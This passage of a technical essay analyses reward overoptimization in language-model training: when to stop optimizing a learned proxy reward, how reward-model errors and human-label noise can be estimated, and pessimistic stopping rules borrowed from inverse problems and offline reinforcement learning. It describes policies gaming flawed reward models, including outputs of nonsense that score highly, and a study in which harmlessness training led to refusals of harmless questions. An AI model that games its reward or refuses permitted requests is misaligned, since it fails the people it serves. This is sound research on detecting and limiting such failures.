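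The gold model rated the trained model's summaries above the reference summaries in 78% of cases with resets and 62% with a tuned fixed penalty. Two of the three other models also improved, by 8 and 16 percentage points, but the third did not. The advantage of resets may be specific to this setting. On a more general set of instructions, with another language model as the judge, resets did about as well as a fixed penalty for two model sizes and worse for a third.

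The difference has no settled explanation. Huang and colleagues show that resets allow a strong penalty at each stage, which keeps the best answers likely enough for training to find them. But their theory has only one reward, so it does not explain why two runs with similar proxy rewards have different gold rewards. Ackermann and colleagues propose that long training between resets leads to policies whose proxy reward is insensitive to small parameter changes, and that r̂ tends to be more accurate for such policies. In their summarization runs, the reward model's error on the current outputs did fall later in each stage. Their proof assumes continuous actions and a normally distributed policy, so the evidence for language models is experimental.

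t alone is therefore not enough for a stopping rule. A rule based only on t or on the average proxy reward would have treated the two summarization runs as nearly equivalent.

### The missing residual

In an inverse problem, a residual much larger than the noise shows that the iterate is still missing part of the true x. The average proxy reward measures how well the policy does according to r̂. Because training maximizes r̂, this average rises whether r̂ is right or wrong, so it gives no comparable information about r.

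In the earlier example with three answers, the true reward peaked near t = 11. Suppose instead that the proxy rewards are exactly right. The policies, proxy rewards and KL divergences are the same as before at every t, but the true reward now keeps rising, so stopping at t = 11 is a mistake. A stopping rule that uses only these three inputs can't be right in both cases. It also needs outside information about the error in the proxy rewards.

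Several quantities could take the place of the residual:

- the remaining proxy gain, which is the highest attainable proxy reward minus the current average;
- the proxy gain per unit of movement away from π₀;
- fresh labels, meaning new human judgements of the current policy's outputs.

The first two depend only on r̂ and the policies, so they are useful only with a separate estimate of the reward error. Fresh labels contain new information about r. Ackermann and colleagues simulated such labels by having the gold model label pairs of outputs from the current policy, and then calculated the proxy's logistic loss on these pairs.

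### Why random error alone does not create a peak

Noise also affects reward optimization and inverse problems differently, because optimizing even a very noisy proxy can keep improving the true reward.

Suppose that under π₀ the true reward r is normally distributed with mean μ, and the error e is independent of r and normally distributed with mean zero. Tilting multiplies their joint density by exp(t(r + e)), which is exp(tr) times exp(te). The density therefore still splits into one factor for r and one for e, and r and e stay independent. For r, the new density is proportional to

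exp(−(r − μ)²/(2Var(r)) + tr).

Completing the square gives a normal distribution with mean μ + t Var(r) and the same variance. The average true reward therefore rises linearly with t, however large the error is. The average error also rises, by t Var(e), so the proxy increasingly overstates the true reward.

For example, if r has standard deviation 1 and e has standard deviation 2, then at t = 2 the average proxy reward has risen by 10 and the average true reward by 2. Four fifths of the gain in proxy reward is error, but more optimization would still increase the true reward.

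The KL divergence from π₀ is t²Var(r̂)/2, or 10 in this example. According to *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026), if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s, a policy at KL divergence K can raise the average reward by at most s√(2K). Here s = √5 and K = 10, so the limit is 10, which is exactly the gain in proxy reward. Optimizing r itself with the same KL divergence would have raised the true reward by √20 ≈ 4.5 instead of 2, so noise makes optimization less efficient but not harmful.

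Independence matters more here than the normal distribution. Whenever r and e are independent, tilting acts on r as if there were no error, so the average true reward cannot fall. (With heavy-tailed errors the tilted policy may not exist, so this argument does not cover them.)

In general, the average true reward changes with t at a rate equal to the covariance of r and r̂ under the current policy, so it peaks where this covariance turns from positive to negative. If r and e are jointly normal, the covariance is the same at every t, even when r and e are correlated. The average true reward then rises, falls or stays constant throughout, with no peak in between. A best stopping time exists only if the relation between the proxy and the true reward changes as the policy reaches different kinds of output.

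A small change to the normal model is enough to produce one. Suppose 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs are ordinary, with r and e independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The other 0.1% are nonsense, with a true reward of exactly −1 and an error that also has mean 0 but has variance 4. Tilting then gives the following results.

| t | Share of nonsense | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
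|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.6 | 6% | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 29% | 7.4 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 99% | 15.0 | −1.0 |

Up to t = 2, the true reward rises almost exactly as it would without the nonsense. It peaks near t = 2.6 and then collapses, because the nonsense outputs with the largest positive errors have the highest proxy rewards of all outputs. A check of r̂ on outputs from the reference policy could easily miss this problem, because a random sample of 500 such outputs has a 61% chance of containing no nonsense.

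## Can the error of a learned reward be measured as a noise level?

Both classical stopping rules use a bound on the noise. A similar rule for rewards would need a figure for the size of the reward error r̂ − r, or a way to work without one. For inverse problems, a theorem from the 1980s limits what any method can achieve without knowing the noise level.

### Bakushinskii's veto

*Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of rule for choosing a stopping point or a penalty. A priori rules use only the noise level δ, a posteriori rules such as the discrepancy principle use δ and the data, and heuristic rules use only the data. For an ill-posed problem, no heuristic rule can guarantee that the error goes to zero as the noise does for every x and every bounded noise. This result, known as Bakushinskii's veto, comes from *Remarks on the choice of regularization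 parameter from quasioptimality and relation tests* (Bakushinskii, 1984), though Clason dates it to 1985.

The proof that Clason gives takes only a few lines. Suppose that a heuristic rule did converge in every case.

1. Apply it to exact data Ax. These data satisfy every noise bound, however small, so the rule must return x itself.
2. Now take other unknowns x₁, x₂, … whose exact data Axₙ come closer and closer to Ax. By the first step, the rule returns xₙ for the data Axₙ.
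3. But Axₙ is also a noisy version of Ax, and its noise A(xₙ − x) shrinks to zero. The answers xₙ must therefore converge to x.

Unknowns with nearly equal data would then always be nearly equal themselves, so the problem would not be ill-posed.

Suppose A integrates a function. Adding the wave cos(100s) to x changes the data by sin(100s)/100, which is never more than 0.01. The new data could be exact data for a function with the wave, or data with an error of up to 0.01 for a function without it. If δ is 0.001, the wave is real, but without δ we can't tell from the data which case we have.

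### Ways round the veto

The veto concerns the worst possible noise, which *The quasi-optimality criterion in the linear functional strategy* (2017) describes as noise that an "antagonistic opponent" chooses. Ordinary measurement errors are less damaging than this worst case, and mathematicians have found several ways to use the difference.

One way to estimate a noise level is to repeat the measurement. In *Beyond the Bakushinkii veto*, Harrach, Jahn and Potthast (2018) average n independent, unbiased measurements of the same data. They estimate the noise in the average by dividing the spread of the measurements by √n, and use this estimate in place of δ in the discrepancy principle. As n grows, the result converges to x in probability at essentially the optimal rate. The theorem assumes that the noise has finite variance but nothing else about its distribution. Averaging is routine in engineering,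 and according to Harrach and colleagues, the first image of a black hole used up to a billion samples.

Convergence in probability makes large errors rare but doesn't limit their size. In a counterexample by Harrach and colleagues, the rule uses the simpler estimate 1/√n and the singular values shrink exponentially. With a probability of at least 10⁻ⁿ, the rule underestimates the noise so badly that the squared error exceeds 100ⁿ/n². The average squared error therefore grows without limit. An "emergency stop", which keeps the regularization parameter from falling below about 1/n, prevents this. For rewards, the natural counterpart would be a fixed upper limit on the optimization strength t, whatever the estimated error.

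Repeated measurements can also show how the noise differs between components. In *A modified discrepancy principle to attain optimal convergence rates under unknown noise*, Jahn (2021) estimates the noise variance of each component and reweights the residual accordingly. The reweighted rule comes close to the best possible convergence rate for random noise, while the plain discrepancy principle tends to stop too late.

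A single set of data can be enough if the noise is irregular. The harmful noise in the proof of the veto has the form A(xₙ − x), so it looks exactly like a signal that has passed through A. Random errors rarely look like this, because A smooths whatever passes through it. Heuristic rules rely on this difference. The quasi-optimality rule, for instance, computes solutions with less and less regularization and picks the point where two consecutive solutions differ least.

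Jahn (2022), in *Noise level free regularisation of general linear inverse problems*, analyses a similar rule for truncated SVD. The rule chooses the truncation level k that minimizes the size of the unused data components divided by the singular value λₖ. At small k the unused components still contain much of the signal, and at large k the division magnifies the noise. With white noise, this rule converges in probability for every x, so the veto does not apply. Becker (2010), in *Regularization of statistical inverse problems and the Bakushinskiĭ veto*, shows that whether the veto holds for random noise depends on which noise distributions are allowed. *Heuristic Parameter Choice Rules for Tikhonov Regularisation with Weakly Bounded Noise* (2018) proves convergence rates for several heuristic rules under explicit conditions on the noise.

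To reach the optimal rate without δ, Jahn has to assume that the components of x shrink regularly, neither too slowly nor too fast, whereas the discrepancy principle only needs them not to shrink too slowly. The average squared error can also diverge. In one example, where each noise component is exactly zero half the time, it is at least 1/(4δ).

Developers can repeat a reward measurement by asking for several judgements of the same answers. Irregular noise has a much weaker counterpart, because a reward model's errors often follow recognizable features of the text, such as apologies, and a reward for apologies looks just like a preference a person might have. Optimization also shifts probability towards outputs with large positive errors, so its effect is closer to that of the antagonistic opponent than to that of white noise.

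### Repeated labels

Repeated judgements measure the noise in the labels. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The earlier formula for disagreement, 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring one answer, then gives a noise variance p(1 − p) of 0.16. If p is the same for every pair, it is 0.8. When people had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, which corresponds to p of about 0.7.

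Agreement between different people also depends on differences in taste and on the available replies. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six annotators compare 120 pairs of answers, then excluded one who agreed less with the others than they did with each other. Excluding that person raises the measured agreement whether or not they were wrong. The other five had a Krippendorff's α of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In most of their disagreements, one annotator chose a tie and another picked a side. When two annotators both picked a side, their agreement averaged 0.68 on a similar scale, or about 84% of pairs if both sides win equally often.

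*SocialArena* (2026) had three annotators choose among four possible replies for each item. All three agreed on 39% of items, compared with 6% by chance, and exactly two agreed on another 53%. Two randomly chosen annotators therefore agreed on about 57% of items. Better instructions for *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) raised the rate of non-disagreement on comparisons from 0.63 to 0.75. Label noise thus depends partly on the labelling procedure, so a figure from one project can't simply serve as δ in another.

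Even an accurate estimate of label noise doesn't give the size of the reward error. In inverse-problem terms, label noise is the noise level for fitting r̂, not for optimizing a policy against r̂, and it averages out with enough labels. If p = 0.8, for example, 100 independent labels of one pair determine the reward gap with a standard error of about 0.25, and a reward model also pools information from many pairs.

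Averaging removes only errors that differ from label to label. The theorem of Harrach and colleagues assumes unbiased measurements, but human judgements may be biased. For instance, if annotators can't run code, they may all prefer a tidy program with a hidden bug. Suppose each judgement of an answer's reward has a random error of standard deviation 1 and a shared error of 0.3. After 10,000 judgements, the estimated noise in the average is 0.01, but the actual error is still about 0.3.

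### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also train several reward models and compare their scores. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten in the same way and found that they scored the same answers differently. Such differences measure sampling variance, the part of r̂ that depends on chance in training. Here they probably understate this variance considerably, because each model has only about 2,000 trainable parameters of its own, on top of a language model shared by all ten.

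Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make the limitation precise. Suppose that the error of model j is c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J models and the uⱼ are independent, all with mean zero over the answers. Then

- the average score has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/J;
- the models' scores have an average variance around their mean of (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

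The second expression does not contain the common error c, so with ten models and Var(u) = 0.5, the disagreement is 0.45 whatever c is. But the error variance of the average score is 0.05 if there is no common error and 0.55 if Var(c) is also 0.5.

Better statistics cannot solve this. Adding any function h of the answers to the true reward and subtracting it from the common error leaves every model's scores unchanged, so the scores alone cannot identify the common error, as Afrin and Shihab conclude. Like the proof of the veto, this argument uses two truths that produce the same data. Telling them apart requires either outside evidence about r or an assumption about the form of the error.

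In practice, the errors that models share are large. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged 1,000 items, and their errors were so correlated that together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Afrin and Shihab tested four reward models and found them equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to an average correlation of 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

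Averaging over an ensemble of reward models still helps somewhat. Selecting among 32 answers to mathematics problems by the average score of five reward models gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than selecting by a single model's score. The average also overstated the quality of the chosen answer less. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly lead to better answers than the average.

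A stopping rule could rely on disagreement only if disagreement were larger where the error is larger. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study in which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found only a weak relation between the two for language reward models. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tests the idea on world models, networks that predict what will happen next in an environment. Disagreement and error had a rank correlation of 0.56 for predictions one step ahead in familiar situations, and the correlation weakened for predictions further ahead. Across all steps pooled together, the number of steps ahead ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. This evidence comes from a different kind of model, but it suggests that disagreement is least informative far from the training data, where a stopping rule for rewards would need it most.

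### Held-out comparisons

Human comparisons that were not used to train the reward model provide the outside evidence that an ensemble lacks. Developers usually report accuracy, the share of comparisons in which r̂ ranks the preferred answer higher. Accuracy depends on both reward error and label noise. If people choose the better answer 80% of the time, even a perfect reward model has an accuracy of only 80%.

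Two labels for each pair can separate these components. Let p̂ be the probability that the reward model predicts for a choice, p the true probability, and z₁ and z₂ the choices of two randomly selected people, coded as 1 or 0. Both choices average p and their random errors are independent, so

average of (z₁ − p̂)(z₂ − p̂) = average of (p − p̂)².

The label noise cancels, leaving the squared error of the reward model's predictions. If p and p̂ are both near 0.8, a single product has a standard deviation of about 0.16, so a thousand pairs with two labels each would determine the mean squared error to within about 0.005. Of the quantities considered so far, this mean squared error is the closest to a measured noise level for r̂.

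Afrin and Shihab use the same device with two external quality scores, which they call anchors. They show that noise in a single anchor cannot be distinguished from an error common to all the reward models, but that using the products of two anchors' deviations removes this noise. The device works only if the two anchors' errors are unrelated and average to zero. When they used two held-out reward models as anchors, the anchors' rank correlation was 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one anchor was therefore a poor guide to quality.

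The product formula measures errors in preference probabilities, not in rewards, so errors in large reward gaps barely change its result. Tang, Chen and He (2026) note in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* that the mean squared error of r̂ itself typically cannot be observed directly from pairwise labels. This limitation matters less if the goal is to win comparisons. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that the win rate is often the real goal, and that an error measure based on pairwise win rates suits best-of-n better than squared error.

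Held-out comparisons also predict the results of optimization poorly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy roughly indicated policy quality for weak reward models, but models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to similarly good policies. Results dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared how benchmarks ranked reward models with the results of optimizing against those models. For best-of-n, the rank correlation was 0.09 for each of two adapted earlier benchmarks and 0.26 for the new one. For a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it was 0.03 and 0.14 for the earlier benchmarks and 0.37 for the new one.

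Part of the explanation is that overall figures include differences between prompts, which are irrelevant when a policy chooses among answers to the same prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Eddie Landesberg on 5,000 prompts, in which the scores were much worse at selecting the best of four answers than their overall correlation with the labels suggested. Also, a held-out set measures an average over the answers it contains, and optimization changes the answers the policy produces.

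### Uniform error and average error

If the error is at most ε for every possible answer, there is little need to stop optimizing early. As shown earlier, optimization can then lower the average true reward by at most 2ε. By the same reasoning, even unlimited optimization of r̂ gives an average true reward within 2ε of the best possible.

A small average error gives far less protection than a small uniform error. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that r̂ is exactly right except on one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs, which have a true reward of 0 and a proxy reward of 1. The root-mean-square error under π₀ is only 0.01. If all other outputs score below 1, unlimited optimization ends at a true reward of 0. The loss can be close to 1, whereas a uniform error of 0.01 would limit it to 0.02. The amount of optimization matters here, since best-of-100 returns one of the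 bad outputs about 1% of the time and best-of-10,000 about 63% of the time.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider methods that can sample from π₀ and evaluate r̂, but receive no new information about r. They compare the result with a good policy π*, whose coverage C is the average of π*(a)/π₀(a) over its own answers. For every such method there is a case in which it falls short of π* by at least

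¼ · √C · ε,

where ε is now the root-mean-square error under π₀. If π* always gives one answer that has probability 1/10,000 under π₀, then C = 10,000, and with ε = 0.01 the shortfall is at least 0.25. No stopping rule that uses only r̂, π₀ and the value of ε can guarantee a smaller one. Stopping early avoids the bad outputs, but it also gives up rare good ones, and an average error does not show which are which.

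The average itself is hard to measure when it depends on rare outputs, such as the nonsense outputs in the earlier example, because a random sample can easily miss them. Afrin and Shihab derive an upper limit on the error variance that allows for such rare cases, and they tried it on mathematics problems with 80 pairs of answers. The estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for what the sample might have missed was about 0.61, so the limit was valid but useless. They calculate that shrinking the allowance to the size of the estimate would require about 100,000 pairs.

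### Approximation or generalization?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the law is about failures of generalization, not of approximation. He starts from the 2ε bound, which implies that a merely imprecise proxy does little harm. In the standard examples, the proxy stops resembling the goal at all once behaviour changes. People began to farm snakes when British officials paid for dead ones, and Soviet factories made tiny, useless nails when they had to maximize the number produced.

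Reward models show the same pattern. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that, when optimized mainly for harmlessness, refused harmless questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a second reward model penalized them. On a dataset of harmful prompts, where refusing is right, the two models did not conflict in this way. The proxy reward for refusals was accurate on harmful prompts but had the wrong sign on these harmless ones.

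*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a stopping rule based on a known bound on the angle between the true and the proxy reward. Wentworth objected that such a bound assumes the approximation that fails in real cases. One of the paper's authors replied that the disagreement comes from how one measures the distance between rewards. The paper gives every combination of situation and action equal weight, so two rewards can seem close because they agree on what the current policy does, yet be far apart by the paper's measure. The author thinks many cases of Goodhart's law are of this kind.

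The earlier example with three answers supports the reply. Under the reference policy, which rarely gives the bad third answer, the correlation between true and proxy reward is 0.82, an angle of 35 degrees. When all three answers are weighted equally, the correlation is −0.24 and the angle is 104 degrees. A known bound on the second angle would have accounted for the failure that optimization later produced. In this sense the theory does cover failures of generalization, which it represents as large angles.

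But equal weights are a poor choice for language, because almost every sequence of words is gibberish. Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, of which 990 are gibberish and get 0 from both rewards. Of the ten sensible answers, five have a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.8, and the other five have the reverse. The angle is only 13 degrees, because both rewards are equal on the gibberish. A reference policy that chooses evenly among the ten sensible answers has an average true reward of 0.9, but fully optimizing the proxy lowers it to 0.8. With equal weights, a small angle limits the loss relative to the full range of rewards, but it does not guarantee that optimization improves on the reference policy.

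The reply also leaves open how to find the angle. Its author concedes that many of the quantities in the theory are hard to approximate, and sees the results as mainly useful for training methods that can estimate the distance during optimization. Wentworth's objection is therefore right about the evidence, though not about the mathematics, because data from the reference policy cannot show how r̂ behaves on outputs that this policy almost never produces.

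The analogy with δ is also weakest here. In an inverse problem, the data stay the same throughout the iteration, so a single noise level applies to every iterate. For a learned reward, the relevant error at optimization strength t is the average of r̂ − r under the tilted policy πₜ, which changes with t. Bounding this error using one measured under π₀ also requires a measure of how far πₜ has moved from π₀.

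## How would a stopping rule based on reward error work?

Suppose a developer has estimated the average reward error under the reference policy π₀. To decide when to stop, the developer also needs to know how much this error can grow as the policy moves away from π₀, and how to weigh that growth against the rising proxy reward. Published work on learning from fixed data provides both. The stopping rule below combines these known bounds and applies them to an optimization path. The combination and the worked examples are derived here rather than taken from published work.

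### How much the error can grow

From here on, δ is the root-mean-square size of the reward error e = r̂ − r over the outputs of π₀. For a policy π, let w(a) = π(a)/π₀(a) be the factor by which it changes the probability of output a. The average of e under π equals the average of w·e under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square sizes, so

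|average of e under π| ≤ δ · √(average of w² under π₀) = δ√(1 + χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence of π from π₀, the average of (w − 1)² under π₀. It is zero if the two policies agree. The factor √(1 + χ²) is the noise amplification and has the same role as √k in the bound √k · δ on the noise error of Landweber iteration.

In an earlier example, r̂ was too high by 1 on one in 10,000 of the reference policy's outputs and exact on the rest, so δ was 0.01. A policy that produces only these bad outputs has w = 10,000 on them and 0 elsewhere. The average of w² is then 10,000, the noise amplification is 100, and the bound is 0.01 × 100 = 1, which is exactly the error in r̂ on this policy's outputs.

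More generally, the bound is exact for any π if the error is proportional to w. Without more information about the error, any smaller factor could make the bound fail.

### The rule and its proof

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy and Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward. Write a(π) = δ√(1 + χ²) for the bound on the difference between them. The rule stops at the policy π̂ on the path for which

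Ĵ(π) − a(π)

is largest. This is a pessimistic rule, because it rates each policy by the lowest true reward that is compatible with the error bound. For any other policy π on the path,

1. J(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π̂) − a(π̂), by the error bound for π̂;
2. Ĵ(π̂) − a(π̂) ≥ Ĵ(π) − a(π), because π̂ has the largest such value;
3. Ĵ(π) − a(π) ≥ J(π) − 2a(π), by the error bound for π.

The true reward reached is therefore at least the highest value of J − 2a on the path. The first line also shows that the true reward is at least Ĵ(π̂) − a(π̂), which the developer can compute without access to the true reward.

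The proof follows *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same argument to choose rules for assigning treatments or advertisements from past records. The error there comes from limited data, while here it comes from the reward model.

On the tilted path, χ² never decreases with t. So if r̂ cannot exceed R, the search along the path can end at the first t where R − a(t) is below the best value of Ĵ − a found so far.

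The rule improves if it considers only gains in reward over π₀, because comparisons leave the overall level of r̂ undetermined. The error in the proxy's gain is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of e under π₀. This bound is zero at π₀. A rule that maximizes the proxy gain minus σ√χ² therefore never selects a policy with lower true reward than the reference policy π₀, provided that σ is correct.

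### Why balancing does not fit

Lepskii's principle and SLOPE test whether estimates agree, which makes sense only if all of them concern the same unknown. Suppose instead that two policies have proxy values of 0 and 1.03, with error bounds of 0.05 and 0.08. The intervals do not overlap, so the second policy is better by at least 0.90. A balancing rule would instead treat the gap as evidence that one of the estimates is biased.

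The pessimistic rule does not require such agreement, but it does require a valid error bound for each policy. It has no internal check on that bound, and a δ that is far too small cannot be detected from the proxy values.

### Example: best-of-n

For best-of-n, the noise amplification has a simple formula. Let u be an output's percentile rank by proxy reward, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average square of this factor is

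1 + χ² = n²/(2n − 1).

This agrees with Mroueh (2024), who shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) in general. The bound is exact if the scores have a continuous distribution and determine the outputs.

Suppose the proxy rewards under π₀ have a standard normal distribution and δ = 0.3.

| n | Average proxy reward | Noise amplification | Error bound a | Proxy minus a |
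|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.87 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 4.03 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

Among these four values of n, the rule picks 16. Doubling n from 16 to 32 adds 0.30 to the proxy reward but 0.35 to the error bound. With δ = 0.1, the best power of two would be 128.

Whether stopping at n = 16 is wise depends on the kind of error, which cannot be determined from δ. If the true reward and the error are independent and normal, the average true reward is 0.91 times the average proxy reward. That gives 1.61 at n = 16 and 1.88 at n = 32, and the average keeps rising, so stopping at 16 misses a real gain. The bound is exact at n = 16 if the error is instead proportional to u¹⁵, which makes it almost zero for a typical output and about 1.7 for the best-scoring ones. The average true reward at n = 16 is then only 0.90, which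 is the value assumed in the rule.

### Example: a tilted policy with rare nonsense

In the second example, 99% of the reference policy's outputs have a standard normal true reward, and r̂ scores them exactly. The other 1% are nonsense with a true reward of −2, and r̂ scores them as −2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so δ is again 0.3.

The tilted path has exact formulas. Let M(t) be the average of exp(t r̂) under π₀, which here is

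M(t) = 0.99 exp(t²/2) + 0.01 exp(−2t + 4.5t²).

The second term divided by M(t) is the share of nonsense, and 1 + χ² equals M(2t)/M(t)².

| t | True reward | Proxy reward | Error bound a | Proxy minus a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.30 | −0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 |
| 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 9.2 | −8.0 |
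| 1.5 | −1.31 | 9.5 | about 60,000 | about −60,000 |

The true reward peaks near t = 0.95. The rule stops near t = 0.6, where the true reward is about 0.57, a little over 70% of the possible improvement. Optimizing until t = 1.5 would have made the policy far worse than π₀. At the stopping point, the actual difference between proxy and true reward is 0.07, about a sixth of the error bound.

In this example, the rule works well even with a poor estimate of δ. If the developer enters a tenth of the correct value, the rule stops near t = 0.8 with a true reward of about 0.73, which is higher than with the correct value. The noise amplification rises so steeply that a tenfold change in δ hardly moves the stopping point.

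A poor estimate of χ² is much more dangerous. At t = 0.6, nonsense outputs contribute almost a quarter of M(2t). Half of that comes from outputs with a proxy reward above 8.8, which π₀ produces about once in 600,000 draws. If the developer estimates both Ĵ and χ² from a sample of π₀'s outputs that contains no nonsense, the scores look standard normal and the rule doesn't stop until about t = 1.35. By then half the outputs are nonsense and the true reward is about −0.3. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its χ² depends only on n.

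### Long training runs

The main weakness of the rule is that the noise amplification grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence. Since 1 + χ² is the average of w under π, and the KL divergence is the average of log w under π, Jensen's inequality gives

√(1 + χ²) ≥ exp(KL/2).

At a KL divergence of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the factor is at least e⁵ ≈ 148. A language model can reach 10 nats on a 500-token answer with an average shift of 0.02 nats per token.

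With δ = 0.3, the error bound at 10 nats is at least 44. If the proxy rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and normal tails, the proxy gain at this distance is at most √20 ≈ 4.5. Even with δ = 0.03, the error bound would cancel the whole gain. The rule would therefore stop long training runs almost immediately, including many that still improve the true reward.

The tilted path makes the problem worse. When the scores are standard normal, its noise amplification is exp(KL), or about 22,000 at 10 nats. Tilting reaches a given proxy reward with the least KL divergence, but not with the least χ² divergence, because it multiplies the probability of the highest-scoring outputs without limit. Best-of-n never multiplies any probability by more than n. With δ = 0.3, the highest guaranteed reward is 0.60 on the tilted path and about 0.91 for best-of-n, while the best possible policy would guarantee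 0.92.

Stronger assumptions about the error allow much more optimization. Suppose that under π₀ the error has mean zero and tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Then the inequality that limits the reward gain also limits the average error under π to s√(2KL). At 10 nats, this limit is 4.5s instead of at least 148δ. For standard normal scores and s = 0.3, the pessimistic value on the tilted path is t − 0.3t = 0.7t, which always increases with t, so the rule never stops.

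The same δ can thus lead to stopping before 1 nat or never stopping, depending on what the developer assumes about rare, large errors. A held-out sample provides little information about such errors. In the nonsense example, the tail bound would need s = 3, ten times the measured δ.

### Pessimism in offline policy learning

The theory behind the rule comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed set of records and cannot try anything new. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, split the loss of a learned policy into three parts:

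- intrinsic uncertainty, which is the error in estimating the best policy;
- spurious correlation, which arises when a policy looks good by chance and misleads the algorithm;
- optimization error, from failing to maximize the estimate.

A small example shows the second part. Suppose one option succeeded in 70% of 10,000 trials. Twenty other options each have a true success rate of 50%, and the records contain two trials of each. There is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the twenty succeeded both times, so an algorithm that picks the highest average will almost certainly choose an option that got lucky. If the algorithm first subtracts 1/√(number of trials) from each average, the well-tested option scores 0.69 and the lucky one scores 0.29. Overoptimization works the same way, except that errors in the reward model, rather than luck, inflate the scores.

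Jin, Yang and Wang prove that subtracting a valid error bound removes the loss from spurious correlation, and that the remaining loss depends only on how well the records cover the best policy. They also show that in linear models no method can improve on this by more than factors that depend on the dimension and the number of steps.

Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins (2023), in *Oracle-Efficient Pessimism*, stress the practical advantage that the error bound only has to be tight for one good policy and may be very loose for all the others. They penalize a policy by the average, over situations, of the sum of π(a)/μ(a) over all actions a, where μ is the policy that produced the records. A standard supervised-learning algorithm can then do the optimization. In their experiments, this did better than no penalty across a wide range of settings, but they tuned the strength of the penalty instead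 of taking it from the theory. A developer using the stopping rule would probably have to tune the factor in front of a(π) too, and the proof would then no longer apply.

Choosing a stopping point also resembles choosing from a finite list of policies. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) studies that problem. Ordinary importance weighting counts a recorded reward of 1 with weight w as w, while the paper's estimate counts it as log(1 + λw)/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 100 counts as 24, so a few rare actions cannot dominate the result. The method selects the policy with the best smoothed estimate. However, it requires records of actual rewards, and smoothing cannot correct a wrong reward model.

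A developer might also want to select the reward model and the amount of pessimism together. In *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Tucker and colleagues (2022) choose among nested model classes and get close to the guarantee for the smallest adequate class, but they assume that the records cover everything any policy might do. They cite an earlier theorem that such selection guarantees are impossible in general if the records cover only good policies. Pessimism works under this weaker condition when the model class is fixed, but a developer who also has to select the class cannot, in general, get a selection guarantee under the same condition.

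### Pessimism when choosing among sampled answers

Huang, Block and colleagues published the closest theory for language models, including the lower bound of ¼ · √C · δ given earlier. The coverage C of a policy π* equals 1 + χ². The pessimistic stopping rule does at most 2√C · δ worse than any policy on its path, which is within a factor of 8 of the lower bound. But this guarantee covers only policies on the path, and a much better policy may lie elsewhere.

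For best-of-n, they prove that the shortfall relative to any π* is at most a constant times

R · C · log(R/δ)/n + √n · δ,

where rewards lie between 0 and R and n is large enough compared with C. The first term shrinks with n, because more samples make it likelier that a good answer is among them. The second grows, because more samples also bring in more outputs that r̂ overrates. It has the same form as the noise error √k · δ of Landweber iteration.

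The two terms balance when n is about (R · C · log(R/δ)/δ)^(2/3). Choosing n this way requires knowing C as well as δ, so it corresponds to fixing the number of Landweber steps in advance. The pessimistic rule uses the observed proxy values instead of C, much as the discrepancy principle uses the residual instead of the smoothness of x.

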